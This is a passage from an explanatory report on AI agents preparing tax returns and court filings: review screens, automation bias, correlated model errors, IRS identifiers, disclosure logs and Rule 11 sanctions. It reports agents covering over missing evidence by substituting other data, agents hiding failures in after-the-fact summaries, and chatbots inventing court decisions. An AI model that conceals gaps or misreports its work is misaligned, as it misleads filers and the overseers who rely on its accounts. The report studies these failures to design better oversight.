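The box for months is deliberately empty because people relied less on a computer's bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A picture of box 1 makes the income figure easy to check, whereas three paragraphs on why the agent believes that Dana earned $46,200 would mostly make it sound convincing.

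The row for missing papers deals with a known weakness of agents. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors reviewed workpapers that AI agents had completed and found that the agents tended to avoid leaving items open. When a procedure needed transactions from after the year's end and the files contained none, agents wrote up the current year's transactions instead. Because the model may have hidden such a gap, ordinary code should produce the list of missing papers by comparing this year's documents with last year's.

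Correcting an item should take no more clicks than accepting it, and the agent should ask for a new approval if it later changes the return by more than a trivial amount. The screen would have caught the Busches' $2 million mortgage deduction, but not an outdated depreciation formula. If Dana started a business, the supplier should send that part of the return to a professional instead of adding a row she couldn't judge. The design draws on experiments with quite different tasks, so a supplier should test it by planting errors in practice returns and counting how many people find them.

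### Does a signature make people honest?

The screen would end with a signature under penalties of perjury. The signature helps establish whose return it is, and many officials once hoped that putting it in the right place on the form could also make people more truthful.

Shu, Mazar and three co-authors reported in *PNAS* in 2012 that people cheated less when they signed an honesty statement before filling in a form than when they signed it afterward. In the original laboratory study, signing first made people 53% less likely to cheat, according to Scientific American's *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*. The paper's two laboratory experiments had only 101 and 60 participants. A third experiment covered 13,488 policies at a car insurer. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of greater honesty.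 At least one insurance company adopted the idea and government agencies around the world tested it, BuzzFeed News reports.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six more studies with 5,794 people in total, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. The last study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants, and by then all five original authors had joined the project. The researchers also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles on average before the original experiment began.

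Data Colada, a blog that examines behavioural research, then published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the file, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage without rounding it. Half of the starting figures for customers' first cars appeared in a second font and looked like slightly altered copies of the other half. The file cannot show who fabricated the data. *PNAS* retracted the paper on September 13, 2021 (Mazar, 2023).

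California's tax agency tested a related idea on real filers. *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (Kennedy, Linos and colleagues, 2020) reports on 11,557 users of a tax program. About half saw a reminder near the start that they must be honest and accurate, with an optional tick-box. The reminder had no detectable effect on the income or tax they reported. After limiting the influence of very high earners, the researchers could rule out an average increase in tax of $15 or more. Fewer than one in 200 of those who saw the reminder clicked on it for more information, so many may have ignored it.

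Some promises do seem to work. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths in a tax game with 21,506 people, and ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording of a promise may therefore matter, but there is no good evidence that moving the signature to the start does. An agent that collected the signature first would not make its user more honest, and the user would be swearing to a return that didn't exist yet.

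None of these experiments measured whether people read what they sign. A signature is poor evidence that the filer has checked anything, and the filer's activity on the approval screen would be better evidence.

### How well professionals review AI work

An accountant can catch legal errors that a filer cannot, but often doesn't see the return before it is filed. According to *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, an opinion article in CPA Practice Advisor, the accountant may get involved only after the tax authority has started asking questions.

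Professionals who review AI work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so bad advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 include cases where it was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

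Other studies give some reason for optimism. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Several of the other studies used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and nothing at stake. An accountant who could face a penalty is closer to the experts, though the pathologists show that expertise does not fully prevent the bias.

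The best legal evidence comes from debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the creditor asked for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant that highlighted and cited the relevant passages made reviewers faster and more accurate. The highlighting may be important. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting cut the time spent on legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

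Tax software could do something similar by linking each figure to its place in the source document. It also has to show its calculations clearly, which agents are not yet good at. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, gave agents 101 financial models to build, and the best agent met the standard for accuracy and clarity on only 16% of them. One mistake was paying a full month's salary twice a month. In a company valuation, skipping a step still produced a plausible number, so a reviewer who checked only the total would probably approve it.

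No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors accountants catch in AI-drafted returns. Until someone runs one, a client who is told that a professional reviewed a return can infer little about how many errors remain.

### The reviewer in name only

Critics of human review argue that it can put the blame on a person who has no control over the filing. Suppose an accountant who used to prepare four returns a day now approves 40 AI drafts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 12 minutes for each return. If a return has 100 fields, the accountant has about seven seconds per field and no time to call a client. The accountant still signs each return and owes the preparer penalty if a position on it was unreasonable.

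A former IRS commissioner takes seriously the danger that review becomes a formality. The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* calls this "control dilution", meaning that the firm's review procedure stays the same on paper while each return gets less scrutiny. The article adds that the law is unclear on how the signing preparer and the AI vendor share responsibility. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also warns that compulsory verification can "become ceremonial". Big firms miss AI errors too. According to CFO Brew, the IRS alert that tells practitioners to review AI output mentions Deloitte Australia, which had to refund part of a $290,000 fee after delivering a report with several hallucinations.

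The objection is strong against a rule that requires only human approval, but weaker against a firm that gives reviewers enough time, lets them stop a filing, and measures what they catch. A firm could limit the number of returns each person approves in a day and record which documents they opened and what they changed. Those records could reveal that a reviewer signed off on 500 drafts without opening a wage statement, and so had not reviewed them.

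A firm can check the quality of its drafts by having an accountant redo a random sample from scratch. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, redoing 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad draft (1 − 0.95^60), provided the accountant recognises every error. The firm can also plant errors in practice drafts. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, about 30% of similar errors are probably getting through. The exercise may also make the reviewer more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often, though this may be because careful students notice more fabrications.

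*From Process to Evidence* objects that statistical methods don't suit generated documents, because a judgement about one document doesn't carry over to the next. The objection is convincing for legal briefs. Tax drafts are more alike, and checking a sample can show that an agent keeps misreading the same form. Sampling can supplement the review of each return but not replace it, because it can't show that a particular return outside the sample is correct.

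### Why agreement between two AIs is weak evidence

A second AI is far cheaper than an accountant and can check every return. Its agreement with the first AI is weaker evidence that a return is correct if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two systems each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions about deductions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions and both right on 81%. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. Now suppose the second system makes the same mistake in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions and right on 86%, so an answer they agree on has a 6.5% chance of being wrong. Agreement with the second system therefore cuts the chance of error by about a third, compared with almost 90% when the errors are independent.

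Models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, so using two of the best does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

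Numerical answers have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models tended to get the same estimates wrong in the same direction. On one set of questions, averaging the answers of 15 models did not reduce their bias. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have shrunk them almost fourfold.

Agents that investigate before they answer are a closer match to a tax agent. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) analysed four agents, built on models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, as they judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate. But 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository where the answer key may be wrong. Without that repository, the agents shared 309 errors,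 still nearly five times the roughly 65 expected.

Some of this overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for everyone, not because the models learned from similar text. The cause makes little difference to a filer, because the second AI is still most likely to repeat the first one's mistake in hard cases, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

A second program is more useful if it does a different job from the first. It can compare each entry with the source document, run the figures through a separate tax engine or look for contradictions, which models catch much more often when that is their task. It must also look up the entries it is checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing planted errors and could look up only a limited number of items. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with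 nine. When it could choose how many items to look up, it nearly always checked all or none, depending on how common it had been told errors were. A supplier should therefore make the second program check every entry and send any disagreement to a person.

### What the receiving authority checks

The IRS first checks an electronic return when it arrives. Its computers can reject a return for a missing anti-fraud number or suspend it over a blank box. These tests establish that the IRS can process the return and that the identifying details match its records. An "accepted" return has passed these tests, but the IRS hasn't necessarily agreed with its deductions. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing voluntary tax compliance through outreach to clients of return preparers* reports that the IRS estimated in 2020 that improperly claimed refundable credits and other benefits had led to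 over $22 billion in overpayments.

The next check compares the return with what others have reported. California's agency compares the tax that filers say their employers withheld with the employers' own reports. If the figures differ, the agency automatically changes the return and writes to the filer, who can send evidence for the original amount. Kennedy and colleagues found that this mismatch was the most common error the agency caught, but it affected fewer than 1% of the returns in their sample.

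NBER's *Could the IRS Prepopulate Income Tax Returns?* lists the reports the IRS receives, which cover wages, unemployment benefits, interest, dividends, share sales, freelance payments and partnership income. If an agent misreads a wage statement, the IRS will probably detect the mismatch, though perhaps only after it has sent the refund. If the agent omits cash from private customers, the IRS may have no report to compare with the return, and an employer's report can't show how many months a child lived at home.

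An authority could use the same reports earlier, by sending the filer a return with the figures already in it. Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS could have used these reports and the previous year's return to accurately pre-fill between 66 and 75 million returns for 2019, or 42% to 48% of the total. Pre-filling would work best for single people without dependants who have only wages. For them, a pre-filled return might be a better safeguard than any AI agent, because it would remove most of the copying that agents get wrong.

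Dana's screen would not remove the need to read the return. Participants in Fonseca and Grimshaw's study often accepted pre-filled figures that were too high. Fonseca and Grimshaw concluded that authorities should pre-fill only items for which they have highly reliable data. They also describe a study of Finnish returns, in which people with pre-filled forms were less likely to claim deductions that the form had left out. Dana's screen would have the same weakness if it showed only what the agent had found.

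The tax authority can also look across millions of returns, which no filer or accountant can do. The IRS already writes to some clients of preparers who appear to have made errors on many returns, telling those clients how to correct their last return and choose a better preparer. It could not do the same for users of a faulty AI agent unless their returns identified the agent.

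## What should be disclosed about an AI agent's part in a filing?

An electronic tax return identifies the software that built it and any paid preparer who signed it, but the IRS's list of identifiers has no entry for an AI agent that decided what to enter. The IRS needs to know about the agent, and so does the filer, who needs to know what it did, what it assumed and what it could not establish. An auditor or judge who looks into an error two years later needs a record of the agent's steps. A line reading "prepared with AI" would help the IRS a little but would hardly help the filer or the judge.

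### How paid preparers identify themselves

The signing preparer must sign the return and add a preparer tax identification number (PTIN), a P followed by eight digits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other assessable penalties with respect to the preparation of tax returns* (2017) requires the preparer to sign a paper return before the client does. The preparer may sign an electronic return later, but must give the client Form 8879, the signature authorisation, along with everything that will go to the IRS, which includes the figures but not the reasoning behind them.

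The penalty in that edition was $50 for each missing signature, up to $25,000 a year. A preparer who charged $300 each for 1,000 unsigned returns in one year would have earned $300,000 and owed at most $25,000 for not signing.

Someone who prepares a tax return but doesn't sign it can also need a preparer tax identification number (PTIN). In a Tax Notes example, employee C interviews the client, applies the law and completes the return, and employee D reviews and signs it. Both need a PTIN. If an AI system does C's job, the IRS has D's PTIN but no identifier for the system.

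A firm also can't have just anyone sign. In one of the regulation's examples, a computer service completes returns that two employees, R and S, have worked on. When the returns are ready, R is out of the city for a week and S is at another office across town for the day. Their colleague T may sign R's returns after reviewing R's information and work, but may not sign S's, because S is available.

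### Who signs when the work is shared

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 84-3* (1984) considered four ways a taxpayer, A, might share the work with a paid consultant, B, who never signs. Each has a close equivalent when a person shares the work with an AI agent.

| What A and B did | The equivalent with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| B filled in the return from A's records and A filed it unchanged | The agent completes the return and the filer submits it |
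| B sent A a statement of all the figures, which A copied onto the form | A chatbot lists the figures and the filer types them in |
| A wrote a draft, B reviewed all of it, and A adopted B's substantial changes | The filer drafts the return and the agent corrects it |
| A signed a return, and B reviewed all of it, changed nothing and mailed it | The filer completes the return, and the agent checks and submits it |

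The IRS held that B should have signed in all four cases, even if the work was called a "draft" or a "statement". If A wrote out the final version, B had to ask for it back to sign it, and would avoid the penalty only if A refused.

An agent's supplier can do the same work without signing, because a signing preparer must be an individual and the IRS excused software companies from signing in 1985. Accountants are not excused. An accountant paid to review the whole of an AI-drafted return is in B's position in the last row, and should expect to sign even if they change nothing. An accountant who only answers a question about one deduction does not have to sign. The ruling is older than the current preparer regulations, under which the professional with primary responsibility for a return signs it if several work on it.

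Filers can check a product that advertises "expert review" by looking for a PTIN on the finished return. If there is none, no professional has accepted responsibility for the whole return.

### Ghost preparers, and agents that look like them

A ghost preparer is paid to prepare a tax return but refuses to sign it or provide a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN). The IRS's *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026* (2026) includes ghost preparers and warns that taxpayers are legally responsible for what is on their returns. Some ghost preparers print the return for the client to sign and mail. Others file electronically but refuse to sign digitally as the paid preparer, according to the IRS's *Beware of "ghost" preparers who don’t sign tax returns* (2021). Either way, Taxgirl explains, the return looks self-prepared to the IRS.

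A return that an AI agent has typed into a consumer tax website looks self-prepared too. The IRS's *Modernized e-File (MeF) Guide for Software Developers and Transmitters* (2025) lists the identifiers that an electronic return can contain:

- a Software ID, which is compulsory, for the program that built the return
- the electronic filing identification number (EFIN) of the business that originated it
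- a 20-character Submission ID, made up of the EFIN, the date and a sequence number
- the PTIN of any paid preparer and the employer number of the preparer's firm
- a site number, starting with S, for returns prepared by volunteers in IRS-sponsored programmes

An IRS (2026) notice also describes a Device ID, a code of 40 or 64 characters. If an agent runs on the filer's own laptop, the Device ID would presumably be the laptop's.

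The Software ID is more useful than the number that GAO criticised in 2009. By 2014, companies needed a new ID for each tax year and each software package, according to the IRS's *Test Package for Electronic Filers of Individual Income Tax Return* (2014). But the ID identifies the tax program, not the person or agent using it.

| Who prepared the return | Paid preparer's number | Software ID |
|---|---|---|
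| The filer, on a tax website | None | The website's |
| A ghost preparer, on the same website | None | The website's |
| An AI agent, on the same website | None | The website's |
| An accountant who corrected and signed an AI draft | The accountant's | The firm's tax software |

The first three rows are identical. A supplier that builds returns in its own tax engine is easier to trace, because the engine needs an ID. But a company that replaced its language model in March would not need a new ID under the 2014 rule, so returns from before and after the change could look alike.

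There is still a large legal difference between a ghost preparer and an AI agent. A ghost preparer breaks a duty to sign the filing and usually hides on purpose, while the agent's supplier may have nothing to hide but has nowhere to enter its name.

### What the IRS's advisers recommended

In its *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, whose members include tax practitioners, state officials and software experts, asks the IRS to publish a plain-language page about the agency's AI. For each use, the page would explain how the IRS did the job before, what the AI does now and how the agency limits the risks. For sensitive uses, such as choosing returns to audit, it would also explain what human reviewers do and how taxpayers can challenge the result. Such a page is needed because the Treasury has taken down its public list of AI uses. But the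 proposal covers the IRS's own systems, not the agents that taxpayers use.

ETAAC wants Congress to make it a crime to prepare returns for pay while intentionally leaving off the signature or a valid PTIN. It also wants the IRS to set minimum standards for paid preparers, which could include a background check and an annual competency exam. If a software company can be a preparer, as the IRS held in 1985, a supplier that charges for returns its agent prepares and knowingly leaves them unsigned would come close to fitting the committee's description of the crime. The statute should either exempt such suppliers or give them a way to identify themselves.

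ETAAC also recommends letting approved companies check EFINs, and later PTINs, in real time. At present the only easy way to verify either number is to ask the person who gave it, who may have stolen or invented it. The IRS may also have approved companies that did not qualify, according to a May 2026 TIGTA report summarised in TheTaxBook's *IRS Approved Potentially Ineligible e-File Providers*. Any identifier for AI agents would have the same problem if nobody checked who was using it.

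### Should returns carry an AI marker?

The best argument for a compulsory marker is that it would expose faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose four tax websites each handle a million returns, and 1% of the returns contain a certain error. An AI agent prepares 10,000 of the returns on each site and makes the error on 5% of them. Each site's error rate rises from 1% to 1.04%, a change nobody would notice. With a marker, the IRS could audit 400 of the agent's returns and find about 20 errors where it expected four. It could then write to the agent's other users and tell the supplier what to fix.

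GAO gave a similar reason in 2009 when it asked the IRS to require a software identifier, saying it would help the IRS target its efforts better. The IRS can also label returns by who helped with them, even when nobody signs as a paid preparer, as it does with the volunteers' site number.

The objections are more about how the marker would work than about whether tracing is useful. One objection is that the marker could carry a stigma. If filers believe that a marked return is more likely to be audited, some will hide their use of an agent, and those who disclose it will bear the extra scrutiny. No published study appears to have tested this or measured how much a marker would help trace errors.

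A more predictable problem is that too many filers would report using AI. Tax companies are adding AI to most of their products, and a yes-or-no box that 90% of filers tick would provide very little information. Many filers also wouldn't know whether to tick it, because they can't see whether a language model or an ordinary formula filled in a line.

The threshold for disclosure is also hard to set. Tax law's distinction between clerical work and a substantive determination would be a sensible one to use. Applying it to each return would be tedious, but a supplier could apply it once to each product.

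These objections are strong against a box for the filer to tick, but much weaker against a code that software attaches automatically to identify the product and its version. The IRS guide already requires separate Software IDs when different programs built different forms within a return. Extending this to a browser agent would require a new field, because the agent only types and the website builds the forms. The agent would have to pass its code to the website. A dishonest supplier could leave the code out, but the IRS could still trace ordinary mistakes to the suppliers that complied.

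A code would do very little for the individual filer. It wouldn't reduce a penalty or show which line of the return to doubt.

### What the filer should hear

Tax practitioners should disclose their use of AI "as appropriate", according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, which reports on the IRS's June 2026 alert on AI. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* gives the fuller wording, that they should disclose "in general or specific terms as needed, the AI activities performed". That sentence comes from the alert's passage on fees and is mainly about explaining what the client is paying for, so it is weak support for claiming that practitioners must tell every client about every use of AI. A preparer who needs a client's written consent to send data to an outside model will have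 to disclose at least that use.

General statements of this kind have limited value. The Current Federal Tax Developments article ends with "Prepared with assistance from NotebookLM", Google's AI research tool. The note is honest, but it doesn't show which of the article's many quotations a person checked.

A disclosure is useful to a filer when it is specific to the return. If the agent tells Dana, the filer in the earlier example, that it treated $3,000 from an after-school club as childcare and found no form from last year's weekend job, she can check both points because she already knows the answers. A general notice such as "AI helped to prepare this return" would give her nothing to check.

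### Doubtful positions and Form 8275

The agent should also tell the filer when it has taken a position that the IRS might reject. The filer can use Form 8275 to disclose the position to the IRS and explain the facts and law behind it. This can remove the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, because the understatement doesn't include disclosed items that had a reasonable basis. It also doesn't include items that had substantial authority, even if the filer didn't disclose them. Tax shelters don't get this relief.

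Suppose a filer's correct tax is $30,000, but the return shows $22,000 because of two doubtful deductions that saved $4,000 each. Both had a reasonable basis, but neither had substantial authority.

| What the filer disclosed | Understatement that counts | Penalty for substantial understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deduction | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| One deduction | $4,000 | None, because it is below the $5,000 threshold |
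| Both deductions | $0 | None |

In every row the filer still owes the $8,000 of tax, plus interest. Surprisingly, in the middle row, disclosing one deduction also protects the other, so the IRS would need a different ground for a penalty, such as poor records.

An agent that claims both deductions without disclosing the doubt therefore costs this filer a defence worth $1,600. Disclosure makes a difference only if the position had a reasonable basis but lacked substantial authority. In that case, a filer who did not disclose loses a fairly mechanical protection and has to argue reasonable cause instead, which is a weaker defence while no court has accepted reliance on an AI agent. Filers who discover the problem early can sometimes fix it, because Treasury regulations also accept disclosure on an amended return filed before the IRS first contacts them about an audit.

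When the law is in real doubt, the agent should stop, explain the choice and let the filer decide whether to claim the item and whether to disclose it on Form 8275. It shouldn't attach the form to everything. Some filers will worry that the form invites an audit, and a supplier that advertises large refunds may be happy to leave it out. But disclosure can also protect a preparer from the penalty for an unreasonable position, so a supplier that expected the IRS to treat it as a preparer would have its own reason to bring up disclosure.

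### A minimum log

A log needs at least six kinds of entry to show how an error got into a return. The examples are from Dana's return.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sources read | Wage statement, box 1, $46,200 | Whether the agent misread a document |
| Questions asked | Whether the club's fees covered school, and Dana's answer | Whether the filer gave accurate information |
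| Assumptions and gaps | No form from the weekend job, which Dana said had ended | Whether anyone knew that something was missing |
| Versions | The model, tax engine and instructions in use that day | Whether other users had the same fault |
| Approval | The exact return Dana approved, the time, and any later change | Whether the return sent was the one she adopted |
| Submission receipt | The Submission ID and the IRS's acceptance or rejection | Whether and when she filed |

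For a doubtful position, the log should also record the legal authority that the agent relied on. This may be difficult with general-purpose products. According to O'Bannon (2026), in *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230*, most of them don't reliably show the statute, regulation or case behind an answer.

Ordinary code should log each of the agent's steps as it happens. A summary the model writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, because agents sometimes hide their failures. The log should record which document the agent opened and what figure it typed, regardless of the reason the agent later gives.

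Tax preparers must keep their due-diligence records for certain credits for three years, and an agent's log should be kept at least as long. The filer should keep a copy, because the supplier may close or delete the account before an audit begins. That copy should be stored securely, since it will contain much of what an identity thief would want. It may also hurt the filer's case, for example if it shows that the agent asked about a cash job and the filer told it to skip the question.

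## How is responsibility assigned for court, customs, immigration and patent filings?

In most US states, anyone can charge to prepare tax returns. Federal courts and the customs, immigration and patent authorities are stricter about paid help, and some have ruled on AI tools. All four require a person to sign the document and hold that person responsible for its contents. They differ on who may charge for help and on whether the signer or the filer suffers most from an AI system's mistakes.

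### Court filings and Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to personally sign each paper filed in a federal trial court. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the omission is promptly fixed.

By presenting a paper to the court, the signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry:

- its purpose is proper, so it is not meant to harass or delay
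- its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will
- its denials of the other side's facts have a basis

This promise covers the lawyer's effort as much as the truth of the filing. A lawyer breaks the rule by never looking up the cases, but not by researching a question properly and still getting it wrong.

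In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer cannot delegate the duty to check a court filing to a partner or a trusted subordinate. This makes practical sense because judges can't look up every citation, and the other side has to pay its lawyers to answer whatever is filed. The signer can stop a bad filing most easily, and the court knows from the signature whom to ask. Since 1993, the signer's firm has normally shared the sanction. The rule applies however an error got into the filing, so courts could apply it to errors made by AI without rewording it.

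Rule 11 also bars judges from fining a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument, though the client can still lose the case. A taxpayer, by contrast, owes the 20% penalty for an accountant's bad work unless they can prove a defence.

### From *Mata* to 2,334 cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented at least six court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, Mata's lawyers kept relying on them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

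In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar decisions. Castel punished them for defending the fakes as well as for filing them. He tied the misconduct to the wording of Rule 11, observing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

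Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of AI hallucinations in legal filings, which had 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Nearly all are decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

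The legal-data company Vaquill AI analysed the 1,492 American entries on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000.

New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. About halfway through the fourth quarter, when Robert interviewed him, Charlotin had logged only 117. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models. The recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions, but this decline is reasonable evidence that invented citations have peaked.

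Other mistakes may be harder to remove. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. A judge can discover a fake case in a minute, but a needless concession looks like ordinary legal writing. Sanctions mostly punish fake citations, although these less visible mistakes may harm the client more. A client who loses because of one would have to sue the lawyer for malpractice, which isn't an option for someone who drafted the brief with a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

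### What judges punished in 2026

In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 after she filed a reply brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements (Chief Judge Elrod, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, 2026). She was defending a colleague whom a trial judge had sanctioned for suing without investigating. She first told the court that she had relied on public versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. They wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been open from the start.

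A month later, another appeals court dealt with more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026). According to Judge Bush's opinion, the court's demands to the two lawyers included copies of every case they had cited and an answer on whether they had used AI. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The court ordered each of them to pay $15,000, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

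Bush adopted a standard from a California case: a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whatever its source. The court therefore didn't need to find that AI had produced the fake citations, and it made no such finding. Having a second AI check the citations would not meet this standard, although it might help the lawyer avoid an embarrassing hearing.

The largest American penalty in the database is $110,204.38, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in Oregon with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. The total includes fee awards, so it is not directly comparable to a fine.

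Sanctions can also harm the client. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended one lawyer's case, then ordered him in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Refunding the client's legal fees does not restore a claim or defence lost this way.

A lawyer can be sanctioned for AI errors even without intending to mislead. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports on a lawyer whose brief contained seven cases invented by ChatGPT. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone, but the appeals court applied an objective test of her conduct. Using a respected supplier's product offers little protection either. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, which is sold to law firms, and the court warned that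 the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

Courts sometimes distinguish between the people who share a filing. In November 2026, a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over the same brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The result is humane, but it could encourage lawyers to sign papers that arrive too late to check.

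### People who represent themselves

A person who files without a lawyer makes the same certification under Rule 11 as a lawyer does. The rule requires an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, so judges can expect less of someone without legal training, who may not know that a realistic citation can be false. This excuse is weaker after the first warning.

Self-represented litigants also face different penalties because they have no licence to lose. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi made a self-represented man pay what Amazon had spent answering his invented citations. In 2023, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and awarded fees, while an Australian court that found fictitious authorities only dismissed the appeal, according to Charlotin. If a litigant cannot pay a costs order, the opponent may bear the loss.

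*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented people. The 885 American entries can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-drafted filings were accurate or how many fakes went unnoticed. They also aren't evidence that self-represented litigants are more careless than lawyers.

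The Supreme Court confirmed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that a corporation may appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. A small company's owner therefore cannot have an AI agent answer a federal lawsuit against the company, although the owner can use one to complete the company's tax return.

### Rules on disclosing AI

A few weeks before the *Mata* sanctions, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. Other judges issued their own orders, so a lawyer's duties can vary by judge.

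The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule for lawyers and self-represented people. It published a draft and received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder instead, Elrod explains. Two years later, the court fined the lawyer in *Fletcher*. A disclosure rule might have made her evasive answers easier to punish. But she had already ignored a duty to check her citations, and a second certificate probably would not have led her to check them.

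Some newer rules focus on checking citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state rule change requiring verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". This applies whether a lawyer copies a fake case from another brief or gets it from a chatbot, so there is no need to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

Disclosure would give courts better information about the tools. Vaquill AI found that, of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 describe the tool only as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", so about four-fifths of the entries can't be used to trace a faulty product. A sensible compromise is to require disclosure from people who have already caused trouble. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, an appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it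 for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

### Does an AI company practise law?

State laws generally let people represent themselves but forbid unlicensed people from practising law for others. *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal case in Chicago, will test whether a chatbot's developer can break such a law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

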